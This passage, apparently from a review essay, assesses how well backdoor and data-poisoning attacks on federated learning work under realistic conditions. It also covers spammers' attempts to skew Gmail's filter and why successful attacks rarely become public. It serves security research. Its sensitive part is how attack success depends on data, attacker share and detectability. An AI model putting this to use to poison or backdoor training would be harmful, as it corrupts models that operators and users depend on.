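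*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether published backdoor attacks still work under more realistic conditions. The study simulated 100 participants, between 1% and 10% of them malicious, and the server picked 10 participants at random in each round. Participants held different kinds of data, some had slow devices, and some lost their connection before they could send an update. Attackers could not enlarge their updates. Random selection alone rules out many attacks in the form originally tested. Some were designed for an attacker who takes part in several chosen rounds in a row, but a given participant in this simulation has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked in five chosen rounds in a row.

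Chen and colleagues judged each of six attacks by its average success over the last tenth of training, on two collections of images, two of text and two of tables. In the idealised conditions of earlier papers, several attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the collections. Under the realistic conditions the results depended heavily on the attack and the data:

- On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.
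- On Texas100, a table of hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase worked consistently, while three others had much lower success at every share of attackers.
- On Purchase100, a table of shopping records, one attack did well at a single share of attackers, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would have noticed.

Attack success sometimes fell as the share of malicious participants rose, and it often varied widely from round to round. An attacker who has to choose a method in advance, for data nobody has tested it on, therefore runs a considerable risk of failure. These results are the clearest support at realistic settings for the view that targeted poisoning is unreliable. They are also consistent with the importance of rare inputs, since EdgeCase uses inputs unlike those that honest participants usually hold.

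Chen and colleagues left their results for random attacks out of the paper because they were incomplete, so the paper does not compare random attacks with targeted ones. Their conditions also favour the attacker more than Gboard's do. One participant in 100 was malicious, ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning, and the server used plain averaging, with no cap or noise. Plain averaging does reflect common practice. Of 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer an averaging rule designed to resist poisoning, though most offer differential privacy. These experiments did not test a targeted attack by 0.1% of several million phones on a model with both a cap and noise.

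In a consortium, how the members train can matter as much as how many there are. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), ten participants train a classifier of drawings, so a single attacker is a tenth of the group. They train only the last layer, on top of a fixed network. A backdoor can then work only if the trigger changes the fixed network's output in a way that the last layer can connect with the attacker's chosen label. If a white mark in the corner of a drawing does not affect that output, no amount of poisoned data will make the model react to the mark. Relabelling circles as doughnuts does not depend on a trigger, and neither does random poisoning, so only some targeted attacks have to meet this condition. This arrangement is increasingly common because adapting a large existing model by training a small part of it takes relatively little computation.

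### Attempts on real systems

Attackers do poison systems that learn from many users. Bursztein (2018), then head of Google's research on abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most common kind of data poisoning his team saw was "model skewing", in which attackers try to shift the boundary between what a classifier accepts and rejects. In his example, groups of spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. He did not say how much extra spam got through.

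The spammers in these attacks wanted the filter to wrongly label one broad kind of input "not spam", and had no interest in making it block ordinary mail. On the spectrum that Barreno and colleagues described, this is closer to targeted than to random poisoning, though much less specific than an attack on one message. The attacks show that spammers want to deliver mail, but they are little evidence of whether targeted or random poisoning is easier. The spammers may have repeated their attempts because earlier ones had worked, or only because false reports took almost no effort to send.

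Access to training data is a more basic obstacle for many attackers. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of people who work with AI about who could access their training data and models. Access was often restricted, and the paper concludes that research on poisoning and backdoors assumes an attacker can alter an unrealistically large fraction of the data. Restricted access makes both targeted and random poisoning harder than experiments suggest. This applies less to collaborative systems, which accept data or updates from outsiders by design. Limiting the fraction of data an attacker can alter also gives little protection against backdoors that need only a few hundred documents.

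Few public reports describe a successful attack on a federated system, but this doesn't show that such attacks are hard, because nobody publishes how many people have tried. Attackers may have easier ways to make money, as Shejwalkar and colleagues argue. Companies also have little reason to announce that somebody corrupted their model. Some attacks may also go undetected, because the evidence is on other people's devices and, with secure aggregation, the operator never sees an individual update.

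The public record is even less useful for comparing targeted and random poisoning, because the two differ in how likely they are to be noticed. Suppose ten targeted attacks and five random ones succeed in a year, and operators discover one of the targeted attacks and four of the random ones. The record would then contain four times as many random attacks as targeted ones, although twice as many targeted attacks had succeeded.
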